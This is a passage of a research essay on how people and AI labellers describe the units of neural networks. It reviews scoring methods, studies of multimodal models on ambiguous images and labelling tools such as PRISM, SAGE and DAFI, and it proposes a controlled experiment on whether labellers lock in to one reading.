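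So a researcher who wants to catch missing readings should use one of the five scores that passed. I still expect these scores to overlook many of them, for two reasons. The first is that Oikarinen and colleagues delete labels at random, whereas a real missing facet may consist entirely of images that activate the unit less strongly. In their experiments, deleting labels lowered recall on highly activating inputs in nearly 99% of cases. In the example of cats and cars, recall on those inputs would not fall at all if the top of the ranking contained only cats. They say that passing their tests is necessary for a good score but not sufficient. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) address part of this problem by having people judge labels across all inputs instead of only the most activating ones.

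The second reason is that only someone who has both scores can see the fall. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.8, "cat faces" gets an F1 of 0.89. A researcher who has only that label can't tell whether the missing 0.11 comes from a second facet, an unreliable judge or a unit that behaves slightly irregularly. The score becomes informative when somebody proposes "cat faces or car fronts" and F1 rises to 1, but proposing that label requires the missing reading.

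### Labels that passed and were wrong

*Passed* here means that a label, or the comparison that led to it, looked good on the usual evidence. The simplest example comes from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Suppose a unit responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, an AI labeller will probably leave out the condition, and the label will get a perfect score because no test passage can contradict it. The same problem arises in a dataset where everything with scales is a fish. When the researchers checked labels against exact text patterns, about half were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

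Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for hidden conditions without using labels. For each SAE unit in a language model, they gave an AI 15 passages that activated the unit, asked for ten similar ones, and checked how many of the new passages also activated the unit. Of 1,347 units whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

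The new passages don't seem to have failed because they were poor imitations. When people judged a sample without knowing where each passage came from, they rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the unit. People could not see in the examples whatever condition the failed passages didn't meet, which supports the view that the problem is with the evidence.

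Only 6% of the high-scoring units failed in this way. But Tian and colleagues could evaluate only 2,061 of the 10,000 units they sampled, after dropping those that responded too rarely or stopped responding when the text was shortened. They say that this may have favoured simpler units, so the true share could be higher. Some failures may also be defects of the SAE. A unit for mathematics may not respond to algebra because the SAE has a separate unit for algebra, and "mathematics" is then a sensible label with an odd exception.

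The closest real counterpart to the baseball label is the label "reasoning" for units in a language model. Researchers often look for such units by comparing text that works through a problem step by step with text that doesn't, then selecting the units that respond much more to the first kind. But step-by-step text also contains many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so reasoning and these words occur together in the data, as baseballs and stripes do.

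Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, separated the two. They took the 100 units with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each unit into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the units responded, depending on the combination.

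An AI then wrote two kinds of passages to separate reasoning from its style, for use on units that had not responded to the inserted words. Some sounded like reasoning but contained none, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay". Others restated reasoning in a different style. The units responded to the first kind but not the second, and Ma and colleagues found no unit that tracked reasoning in every test.

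Their standard is strict. A unit that responds both to reasoning and to the word "wait" fails it, even though the label "reasoning" would be incomplete rather than simply wrong. The result is still a serious warning, because large differences in how these units responded to the two kinds of text had made "reasoning" look like a good label for all of them.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, suggest the more routine precaution of filling tests with non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. This should expose "baseballs" more often, since a plain white ball would be a natural choice. It would not help with "cat faces", because the overlooked car fronts do activate the unit.

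### One label for a hundred units

A label can also be accurate without identifying its unit. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 SAE units that experts had labelled by hand, taken from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels. They labelled 101 units "plural nouns", and 82% of units shared a label with at least one other.

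McCann also measures this in bits. Picking out one unit from 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and a label provides 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven units (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

The paper's counts do not add up. It reports 470 labelled units from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which makes 747, or 746 without the one duplicate it mentions. That is 24 more than the 722 it analyses. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. Even if each of the 24 had its own label, 593 of 746 units (79%) would still share a label.

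How the experts found these units matters more. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, labelled them while studying how language models do certain tasks. A major one was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "has" and "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees". Anyone who investigates that task will find many units that respond to plural nouns, so a random sample of units would probably produce less repetition. Some of the repetition is also harmless, because the 101 units come from 18 places in the two models (each place is one component of one layer), and a model may well represent the same grammatical fact at several stages.

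McCann calls this descriptive collision: many units share one label, which may be true of all of them. Unit 55 has the reverse problem, because its label might give only one of several valid readings. Solving one problem would not solve the other. "Cat faces or car fronts" is a complete label even if it also fits ten other units, and a hundred units with a hundred different labels could each have a facet that nobody has noticed.

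The two problems overlap when a shared label leaves out what makes each unit different. The experts' notes on the "plural nouns" units mention algebra, scientific writing and several languages. Seventy units in the collection have notes, and 39 of those notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". These experts had noticed more than a label of about three words could hold, and had not locked in to a reading. Anyone who later reads only the label will miss what they noticed.

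Less expert labellers seem to miss things in a more systematic way. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Marks and colleagues, reports that the crowdworkers who rated its units often made the mistake of labelling a unit by topic, such as "text about politics", and ignoring grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. The paper gives no figure for how often this happened, but it is one of the few direct reports of people looking at a unit's examples and repeatedly overlooking the same kind of reading.

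### Using other units as the test

McCann proposes two new scores. The simpler one divides a label's detection score by the number of units that share the label, which is 101 for "plural nouns". This is crude because it penalises common labels even when they are correct, and a labeller could avoid the penalty by changing a word.

The other, the discrimination score, is more promising. For a unit f, a researcher finds the k other units whose activating texts overlap most with its own. For each of these neighbours, g, the researcher collects texts t⁺ that activate f but not g, and texts t⁻ that activate g but not f. An AI judge sees only f's label and estimates how likely each text is to activate f. The score is

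D(f) = (1/k) Σ_g P[ J(t⁺) > J(t⁻) ]

where J is the judge's estimate. D is 1 if the label always leads the judge to prefer the texts that really activate f. It is about 0.5 if the label fits the neighbours equally well, as "plural nouns" would for two plural-noun units. McCann suggests using eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a similar method in a blog post. The method finds a unit's neighbours by comparing the units' directions in the SAE, and tests whether a label is precise enough to tell the unit from its neighbours.

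Although McCann designed the discrimination score for collision, it could also expose missing and mistaken readings. If the network containing the unit that responds to stripes but has the label "baseballs" also has a unit that responds to baseballs, the two overlap heavily, so the second is a neighbour of the first. Images of striped shirts and zebras activate only the first unit, and images of balls with no visible stitching activate only the second. The judge, relying on the label, prefers the ball every time, so D for this neighbour is 0. These images are separating stimuli, which the researcher has found without having to think of stripes.

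Comparing a unit with a neighbour could also reveal a missing facet. Suppose a unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, and its neighbour responds only to cats. The images that activate the unit but not the neighbour are the car fronts, and a judge given the label "cat faces" will rank them below any cat. But the calculation also needs images that activate the neighbour but not the unit. If the unit responds to every cat that the neighbour responds to, no such images exist and the score is undefined for that pair. If the neighbour responded to dogs instead, the judge would do well on the cats and badly only on the cars, and the score would again be around 90%.

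McCann has not yet tried the discrimination score on real units. How often it would catch a one-sided label depends on how often a network has a unit for the rival reading, and nobody has measured that. If no unit responds to baseballs, for example, the test will not include the plain white ball.

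## Do AI labellers report more than one reading?

AI models now write most of the labels that such tests score. Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing SAE units, gets its labels by showing a language model the text that most activates each unit. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Neuronpedia gives only one explanation per unit, although many units respond to several patterns.

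AI labellers would avoid weaknesses that only people have, since they have no brain areas to tire and can start each unit without carrying over what they saw in the last one. But lock-in may have a more general cause, such as stopping at the first reading that fits, and a model trained on human writing could do the same. This would then do more damage than it does in one person, because a single model may label every unit in a network.

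### Ambiguous pictures

*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest AI counterpart to the experiments on uninformed observers. An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is a language model that also accepts images. The paper mainly covers five models from the LLaVA family, which feed the output of CLIP's image network into a language model.

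None of the models identified the duck-rabbit as an illusion when asked to describe it. The drawing is famous and might have been in their training data, so the researchers also generated 50 new pictures. Each looks like a duck's head at one angle and a rabbit's head when turned by 90 degrees. The researchers chose these from 100 candidates, keeping those in which another model, GPT-5-nano, named the intended animal at least four times out of five at each angle. As controls, they made pictures in the same style with a duck and a rabbit side by side, and pictures with only one of the animals.

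The standard instruction was "List every animal in the image, each in one word", and the researchers supplied the first words of the answer, "I see a". All five models favoured the duck when the duck-rabbit was upright, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more probable. The preferred reading also reversed at some angle for 40 to 44 of the 50 generated pictures, depending on the model. It did not reverse for the controls with two animals.

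Verbal cues also affected the answers. Adding "It's Easter" to the question made "rabbit" more likely, much as the season did for people in the Swiss study. A first-letter cue, such as "It starts with 'r'", had a larger effect. The cues had little effect when the picture didn't support them. In the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter cues raised the probability of the cued animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 for ambiguous pictures, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 for pictures that showed just the other animal.

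So context influences which reading these models report, as it does with people. The models also tend to report only one reading. Takatsuki and colleagues took the most probable completions of each answer and added up the share that named more than one animal. For the generated pictures, at the angle where duck and rabbit were about equally likely, this share was about 10% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3% or less in the other four models. For the controls with two animals, it was at least 98% in every model, so the models had no general difficulty naming two.

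Naming only one animal may not be a mistake. The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a single head, so someone asked to list the animals in it could reasonably give one. The models also seem to treat the ambiguous pictures as showing one thing. When asked how many objects were in the image, they answered "1" for these pictures with a probability of 0.88 to 0.99, and "2" for the two-animal controls with a probability of 0.87 to 0.99.

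The raven-bear, a figure-ground drawing, is a useful exception because its two readings can more easily pass for two separate things. Three of the models gave lower probabilities (0.18 to 0.60) to the answer that it shows one object, and they put 43% to 51% of their probability on answers that named both animals. The other two models gave a high probability to one object and never named both.

The researchers tested whether the model's count of objects affects its answer. While the model processed an ambiguous picture, they copied into it the internal representation of one small piece of a control picture showing two animals. For a few pieces, this made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". In one of the five models, however, some pieces made "and" more likely without changing the count much, so the count cannot fully explain the answer.

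If labellers work in a similar way, the wording of the request could matter a good deal. "What does this unit respond to?" sounds like a question with one answer. When Takatsuki and colleagues told models, "There are two animals," the share of answers naming several animals rose to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models and to between 13% and 19% in several others, but hardly changed in three models from outside the LLaVA family. This hint gives roughly the information that human viewers have when they know a figure is reversible but don't know the alternative. Some of the increase may also come from models simply going along with the hint, because the count included any two different animals, such as "a rabbit and a cat".

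All nine models in the study date from 2023 to 2025 and are small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the far more capable frontier models of late 2026. Those models would very likely recognise the duck-rabbit and recite both readings, so newly generated pictures would test them better.

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024), an older benchmark now mainly of historical interest, tested 12 models on 29 ambiguous pictures. Most models strongly favoured one reading. Changing the brightness or tint of the pictures had little effect, rotating them had more, and changing the wording of the prompt had the most. The models' preferences only partly matched the first impressions of three human annotators. In the main comparison, the researchers supplied both readings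 and measured which one each model assigned the higher probability, so the result does not show whether a model would have mentioned both unprompted.

In the same study, some models had almost opposite preferences for certain pictures. They had learned from the same images and captions but contained different language models, so an AI labeller's first reading may depend heavily on which language model it uses. Han and colleagues also observe that different language models often explain the same unit differently. Comparing these explanations could be an easy way to collect rival readings, though Han and colleagues treat the disagreement as a lack of rigour.

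### Two readings inside, one in the answer

When a person reports only a duck, an experimenter can't easily tell whether they also saw the rabbit but didn't mention it. When a model reports only a duck, researchers can examine its internal activations for evidence that it also represented the rabbit.

Takatsuki and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B represented some patches of the duck-rabbit as "bird" and others as "rabbit" in the same run. When they erased the patches for one animal, the probability of naming that animal fell almost to zero. The scores for both words rose from about the twentieth layer and competed until the final output.

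*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) also concludes that LLaVA-1.6-7B commits to one reading after the visual stage. Agate trained an SAE on the part of CLIP that supplies LLaVA's language model. For 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures (72%), SAE directions for both readings were active at once. These included all 12 of the duck-rabbit pictures for which the model's captions normally favoured one animal. For pictures with a strong default reading, intervening on the activations in that part of CLIP changed a third of the captions to "rabbit". No intervention changed the captions for the eight drawings that can be seen as a young or an old woman, even though directions for both readings were active in seven of them.

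This evidence is slightly circular here because it assumes that the SAE directions are labelled correctly. The captions that changed to "rabbit" give some reassurance that the rabbit directions do concern rabbits.

A model that reports one reading may still represent a second that it rarely mentions, in which case asking repeatedly may reveal it. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the second reading, at least one of 20 answers will do so about 88% of the time. With a 1% chance per answer, this falls to 18%. If the model doesn't represent the second reading at all, perhaps because all the examples show the same facet, repeating the question won't help.

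### Five labels for every unit

Another approach is to divide the evidence before the labeller sees it. The PRISM method, from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, does this for units in language models:

1. Run a large collection of web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and record the unit's average activation on each excerpt.
2. Choose 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of these activations.
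3. Use a second model to turn each excerpt into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five groups with k-means.
4. For each group, show an AI the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, with the most active words in brackets, and ask for one short description of what they have in common.

The second step makes a weaker facet more likely to appear than it would be in a list of only the highest activations. The fourth makes lock-in less likely, because the labeller has to describe every group and can't stop after describing the first.

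Gemini 1.5 Pro, the AI that writes the labels, also writes ten texts that fit each label so that it can be scored. The score is the probability that the unit responds more strongly to one of these texts than to a random control text, so a useless label scores about 0.5. The researchers tested about 60 units from each of four models and compared PRISM with earlier methods that give each unit one label.

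| Units | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average of five | One label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE units | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The paper emphasises the best-of-five scores, but its own sanity checks show that these are generous. When the researchers reassigned GPT-2 XL's labels to neurons at random, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as a single genuine label (0.64). The average of the five reassigned labels was 0.52. Labels for groups of unrelated sentences did only slightly better, with a best of 0.68 and an average of 0.54. Picking the best of five scores can therefore account for a large part of PRISM's apparent lead. The real labels do carry information, since they beat the random ones on both best and average scores, but on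 average they only match the single label for GPT-2 XL and do worse for the other models.

A tie would still be a good result if the five labels described five different things, because together they would cover more of what the unit responds to. These scores can't show whether the labels differ, because each label gets its own test texts, and five rewordings of one accurate label would all score very well.

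PRISM also produces five descriptions for every unit, however many readings the unit has. Some facets of a unit with eight must share a group or go missing, while a unit with only one still gets five descriptions, whose similarity is meant to show that it is monosemantic. This check can mislead because k-means groups the excerpts by overall meaning, not by what in them activates the unit. For example, the excerpts for a unit that responds only to the word "can't" might fall into groups about cooking, sport, politics, software and family life, and a labeller that mentions those subjects will make the unit look polysemantic. According to the paper, the AI tended to add context to the obvious trigger, whereas a human annotator often left the context out.

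The paper's main example, neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, may have this problem. OpenAI listed the neuron as "possibly monosemantic" in 2023. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. The paper takes these labels as evidence of several distinct concepts, which may be right. But a neuron that responded mainly to "a" could plausibly receive all three, because "a few weeks" and "a wonderful experience" both contain an indefinite article. Testing the neuron on "seven weeks" and "my experience", which don't, would help to show which explanation is correct.

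One of the paper's co-authors also labelled the groups for six units without seeing the AI's labels. For one polysemantic neuron, the human and the AI both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but only the human mentioned encryption and separation, and only the AI mentioned recollection and personal experiences. They differed even though they looked at the same evidence, already sorted into groups. The sample is small, with only six units and one human annotator.

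A labeller can also put several readings into one long label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a unit with five unrelated triggers can score as well as a unit with one, provided the label lists all five. This is appropriate if the aim is a complete label, but it means that a high score is no evidence that a unit has a single meaning. The paper adds that frequently active polysemantic units benefit most, because the labeller sees more examples of them. Units that rarely activate are presumably more likely to get one-sided labels.

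### Labellers that test their own hypotheses

Several labellers from 2025 and 2026 propose more than one reading and check each against the unit. In SAGE, GPT-5 examines ten top-activating passages and writes four hypotheses. It is prompted for an alternative explanation and for a case that should not activate the unit, so it at least has to look for a second reading. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the unit, measures the response, and then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another text. The final label combines the accepted hypotheses.

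Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 SAE units from three language models, using GPT-5 for both. One test measured how often sentences written from a label drove the unit to at least half of its highest activation in the original examples. SAGE did better in all 12 layers tested, and in one layer of GPT-OSS-20b it reached 67%, compared with 12% for Neuronpedia's method. SAGE had a smaller advantage at predicting activations on new text.

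In most of its published successes, SAGE narrows an existing label. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one unit in Qwen3-4B was English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no response, and concluded that the unit detects the ending of "can't". SAGE corrected a wrong reading here, but the example doesn't show that it can find a reading that a label leaves out.

All of SAGE's hypotheses start from the same ten passages. Increasing the number of initial hypotheses from five to fifteen raised prediction accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667, and Han and colleagues explain that the additional ones were often redundant. (The paper gives the standard number of initial hypotheses as four in one place and ten in another.) The students who looked at the whale-kangaroo silhouette also tended to list variants of their first answer. But many of the units SAGE examined may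 have had no second reading.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) deliberately begin with broad descriptions. An AI splits these into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups the conditions by meaning without fixing the number of groups in advance. Another AI then rewrites a representative condition from each group for up to five rounds, guided by how well that condition predicts the neuron's activations. The method finds an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 readings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models.

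These counts are hard to interpret because NeuronScope groups the AI's sentences, whereas PRISM groups the texts that activate the unit. NeuronScope therefore cannot add a reading that is missing from the AI's first draft, and it may count one idea twice if the AI phrases it in two ways. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the final readings are the word "Rolla", the names of towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of any towns in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so it fits all three. The second and third readings are competing accounts that predict different responses to a town with no notable institution, but they are listed together, and the reader has to choose between them.

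Plausible labels can also fail completely, as two cases in *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) show. Neuronpedia labelled unit 1943 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax related to web development or programming. A test sentence about HTML fitted this label but produced an activation of zero, while a sentence about the Dart programming language produced 135.5. In the other case, GPT-5 labelled a unit in Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" produced zero. The new label was film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing such titles produced 12.4.

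"Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so examples of this kind would have fitted GPT-5's label. The new label may also need revising. The successful test sentence contained both film titles and the word "hates", so we can't tell from it whether the unit activates only when both are present. "My brother hates Mondays", which contains no film title, would be a better test.

SAEExplainer learns to write labels from activations. A model proposes several labels for a unit, another AI writes texts to fit each, and training favours the label whose texts reach the highest activation. This discourages labels whose texts don't activate the unit, but it doesn't reward finding a second facet. In the earlier made-up example, one facet of the unit peaks at 10 and another at 9. A label that names only the first facet can score 10, and a label that names both can't score higher.

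The newest of these labellers, DAFI, also checks inputs that lie just outside a label. Its input score, described in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), combines how often texts that fit the label activate the unit with how often near misses leave it inactive. DAFI scored 91.4% on 100 units, against 78.3% for SAGE. Like other tests built from a label, this one can overlook a facet that the label omits. The label "cat faces" could score 100% for a unit that also responds to car fronts, because the test texts would not include cars.

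DAFI also labels what a unit does to the model's output. Among 215 units with good labels for both inputs and effects, the two labels differed in meaning for 70.7%. For example, one unit responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A label that covers every input can therefore still leave out part of the unit's role in the model.

DAFI has one tool that can find a reading that nobody has thought of. It inserts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and records which ones activate the unit. In some cases this revealed activating tokens that were absent from the available dataset examples. Labels that began from this search scored 88.5% after refinement, slightly below the 91.4% for labels that began from Neuronpedia's examples. A single template will miss units that respond only in a longer context. The search also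 depends on having a finite vocabulary, and for a vision model there is no comparable list of everything a picture might contain.

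## An experiment to test for one-sided readings of features

Experiments on ambiguous figures keep the picture the same and vary what the viewer knows. Studies of how people read units have mostly varied the pictures or the network and given everyone the same instructions. No published study seems to have varied what people know about a unit's possible ambiguity before they label it. The experiment proposed here would do that. The case for lock-in depends on the premise that people settle on a reading of a unit's pictures much as they settle on a percept of an ambiguous figure, and the experiment would test that premise.

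### The closest existing studies

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that many interpretability studies skip controlled experiments on people. They also warned that inspecting pictures can act as a Rorschach test, reinforcing whatever the researcher already believes. A few groups have since run controlled experiments on people. In the 2021 study with patched photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues gave separate groups of 50 online participants different kinds of reference image, but did not vary what the groups knew about ambiguity.

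A user study in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) comes closer. Participants looked at grids of 20 image patches and said whether they saw no theme, one, two, or three or more. Some grids came from a single unit with clear examples. Others mixed examples from two such units, so the researchers knew that these grids contained a second theme. But the instructions told all participants that a grid might have several themes, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. Participants also only counted the themes and did not name them.

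This study's rule for excluding careless participants wouldn't suit a test for lock-in. The researchers dropped everyone who got fewer than 72% of the known grids right, which left 85 of 108 sets of results. That was reasonable for checking an automatic measure of polysemanticity against human judgement. But in a study of lock-in, someone who keeps seeing one theme in a two-theme grid may be careless or may be showing the effect under study, so the study would need attention checks that don't depend on seeing a second theme.

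### Units with known answers

Researchers can count missed readings only if they know which readings exist. Most units in the experiment should therefore be planted, meaning that they are artificial and respond to patterns the researchers have chosen.

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built 85 planted units to test MAIA, an AI agent that labels units by running experiments on them. Each planted unit is a program that looks for something named in a text description, and its activation is the program's confidence that the image contains it. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or musical instruments. Others respond to one concept only when a second is present, such as a dog with a leash.

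Human experts labelled a quarter of the planted units. Judges preferred MAIA's labels to the experts' 53% of the time. That figure pools all three kinds of unit, so it doesn't show how often an expert wrote "trains" and left out the instruments.

The proposed experiment needs about 24 units that respond to two patterns and 48 controls that respond to one. Each two-pattern unit has two controls, one related to each of its patterns. For the unit that responds to trains and instruments, one control might respond to buses and the other to microphones.

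The experiment should also include some natural units, because planted units are tidier than real ones and are limited to simple concepts that a detection program can find. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) describes a way to find candidates. The method sorts the 50 image patches that activate a unit most into two to five clusters, then multiplies three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how well they match the dataset's categories, and how clearly each one matches a particular phrase. In one high-scoring unit, channel 1680 in a late layer of ResNet-50, the patches split about 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage or other background textures.

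A high score alone does not confirm a second reading. Gupta and Kumar compare each score with what chance would produce, but as they describe it, they create the chance data for the separation score by rotating all the points together. This leaves every distance between the points unchanged, so the clusters should be just as well separated afterwards. They also swapped patches in images for ten high-scoring units. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, but one from the unit's other cluster lowered it. The drop is odd if both clusters excite the unit, although the new patch may have clashed with the rest of the image.

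The experiment should therefore include a natural unit only after tests with separating stimuli have confirmed both readings. For channel 1680, pictures of columns without foliage and pictures of foliage without columns should each activate the unit more than matched pictures with neither.

### What each person sees and knows

Each participant labels two units, starting with one of two related controls chosen at random. The control shows how often people invent a second reading, and it sets the context for the next unit. If context matters as much as it does for ambiguous figures, people should be more likely to notice trains after labelling the bus unit, and instruments after labelling the microphone unit.

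The two-pattern unit comes next. Participants see nine pictures of one of these kinds:

- **One facet:** all nine show trains.
- **Both facets:** seven show trains and two show instruments.
- **Blend:** each picture merges a train with an instrument, as some feature visualisations do.

The two patterns swap roles for half of the participants. A pilot should settle the split of seven to two, because everyone may notice both patterns if the split is even. Researchers could make the blends by adapting the method Takatsuki and colleagues used to generate new duck-rabbit pictures. They should also make matching pictures of each pattern alone, to check that people can recognise it in that style.

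Participants are also randomly assigned to one of three groups, which get different instructions. The uninformed group reads only "Describe what this unit responds to." The warned group is also told that some units respond to several kinds of thing and others to only one. The informed group gets the warning and a list of three candidates, such as trains, instruments and corn. Two of the candidates are correct and one is a decoy, except for control units, where one is correct and two are decoys. Without decoys, people could copy both readings from the instructions without looking for them in the pictures.

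Using separate groups avoids the problem with Rock and Mitchener's method, which tested the same people twice.

### What to measure

The main measure is the share of people whose label covers both patterns. It requires a scoring rule, because it isn't always clear how many readings a label contains. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "airplane" and "airport", which could be two concepts or one concept related to aviation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons from one that responds to dice and poetry, but calls this distinction currently subjective.

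The experiment can avoid this argument by scoring how well judges can use a label to predict the unit's activity. Two judges who don't know which group a label came from use it to sort 20 new pictures into those that should activate the unit and those that should not. "Aviation" gets credit for both patterns if the judges pick the aeroplanes and the airports, but loses credit if they also pick hot-air balloons that leave the unit inactive.

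The experiment also records how long people take to write the second reading. The analysis should treat those who never write it as still searching at the four-minute limit. Leaving them out would make the uninformed group look faster than it was. Participants rate their confidence from 1 to 5, as in the study by Colin and colleagues. For the controls, the researchers count labels that add a pattern the unit doesn't respond to.

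After labelling the two-pattern unit, participants may run one test. They first write down the picture they would most like to try. They then choose one from a menu of six, see how strongly the unit responds, and can revise their label. One picture on the menu shows only trains, one shows only instruments, one shows both, and three show neither. If a participant wrote "trains", only the picture of an instrument alone can show that the unit also responds to instruments, and a random choice would pick it one time in six.

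The written request has to come before the menu because the menu may suggest the missing reading. Some researchers want to run tests of this kind. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts tried a tool for checking AI-written labels of SAE units, and one asked for a way to enter text and see whether the unit activated.

### What the three views predict

The table shows how many people should cover both patterns in each cell. The viewer and evidence columns refer to the label people write before the test, and the last column refers to their label afterwards.

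| Pictures | Group | If the viewer is at fault | If the evidence is at fault | If prediction corrects readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One facet | Uninformed | Few | Few | Most |
| One facet | Warned | Few | Few | Most |
| One facet | Informed | Few | Few | Most |
| Both facets | Uninformed | Few | Most | Most |
| Both facets | Warned | More | Most | Most |
| Both facets | Informed | Most | Most | Most |
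| Blend | Uninformed | Few | Same in all groups | Most |
| Blend | Warned | More | Same in all groups | Most |
| Blend | Informed | Most | Same in all groups | Most |

When both facets are on the screen, the uninformed and informed groups should differ greatly if the viewer causes one-sided readings, and not at all if the evidence does. If uninformed people list the instruments about as often as informed people do, and the control they labelled first makes no difference, lock-in is not a serious problem for pictures like these. If they miss instruments that the informed group finds in the same nine pictures, the evidence can't be the whole explanation.

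The blends are harder to interpret. If the problem lies in the evidence, the share depends on how clear the picture is, and knowing the candidates should add little. But a list of candidates can help people make out a blurry picture, which isn't quite the same as freeing them from a reading they had already settled on. People's first answers help distinguish these two effects, because someone who confidently writes "trains" has settled on a reading, while someone who writes "some kind of metal shape" has not.

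It's quite possible that uninformed people will do well on separate photographs and badly on blends. That would mean lock-in affects the reading of feature visualisations more than the reading of dataset examples.

With only one facet on the screen, nobody has a reason to mention instruments at first, so these cells mainly test whether prediction corrects a label. Prediction fails if most labels still leave out a pattern after the test. It also fails if people choose the separating stimulus only when they had already thought of the second reading, because testing would then only confirm what they already knew. The written requests should show this most clearly. If people who saw nine trains mostly ask for another train, a correction depends on somebody else including the violin among the choices.

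The single-pattern units are controls. If the warning makes people add a second pattern to them just as often as to two-pattern units, it has made them guess more without helping them notice patterns they had missed.

### How many people

To compare the shares p₁ and p₂ in two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each group needs

n = [1.960 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

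people, where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. Suppose one third of uninformed people cover both patterns and two thirds of informed people do. Then p̄ = 1/2 and

n = (1.960 × 0.7071 + 0.842 × 0.6667)² × 9 ≈ 34.1

which rounds up to 35 per group. If the second share is one half, p̄ = 5/12 and

n = (1.960 × 0.6972 + 0.842 × 0.6872)² × 36 ≈ 136.2

which rounds up to 137. Halving the difference makes the experiment about four times as large.

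A general warning may have an even smaller effect. The experiment would need 228 people per group to detect a rise from 50% to 63%, like the one Rock, Hall and Davis found.

The experiment has nine cells, so it needs 315 people at 35 per cell, or 1,233 at 137 per cell. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes, and about 86% of participants passed the study's checks. At the same rates, the smaller version would cost about $1,100 and the larger one about $4,200, before any recruitment platform fees.

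The larger version is worth the money because some predictions are that groups will not differ. If two groups of 35 score about the same, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends more than 20 percentage points in each direction, so it can't rule out considerable lock-in. With 137 per group, it extends about 12 points.

Each person should label only one two-pattern unit, because the test on the first one would teach them that a unit can have two readings, and they would no longer be uninformed. This requires more participants than having each person label many units. The researchers should give different people different units so that the result doesn't depend on one memorable pair of patterns. They should also specify their main comparison in advance, since with nine cells and several measures, a difference could easily appear by chance. The natural choice is to compare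 uninformed and informed people who see both facets on the screen.

### A routine for labelling real units

A research group with units to label can't wait for the results, so it needs a routine that works reasonably well whether the viewer or the evidence is at fault.

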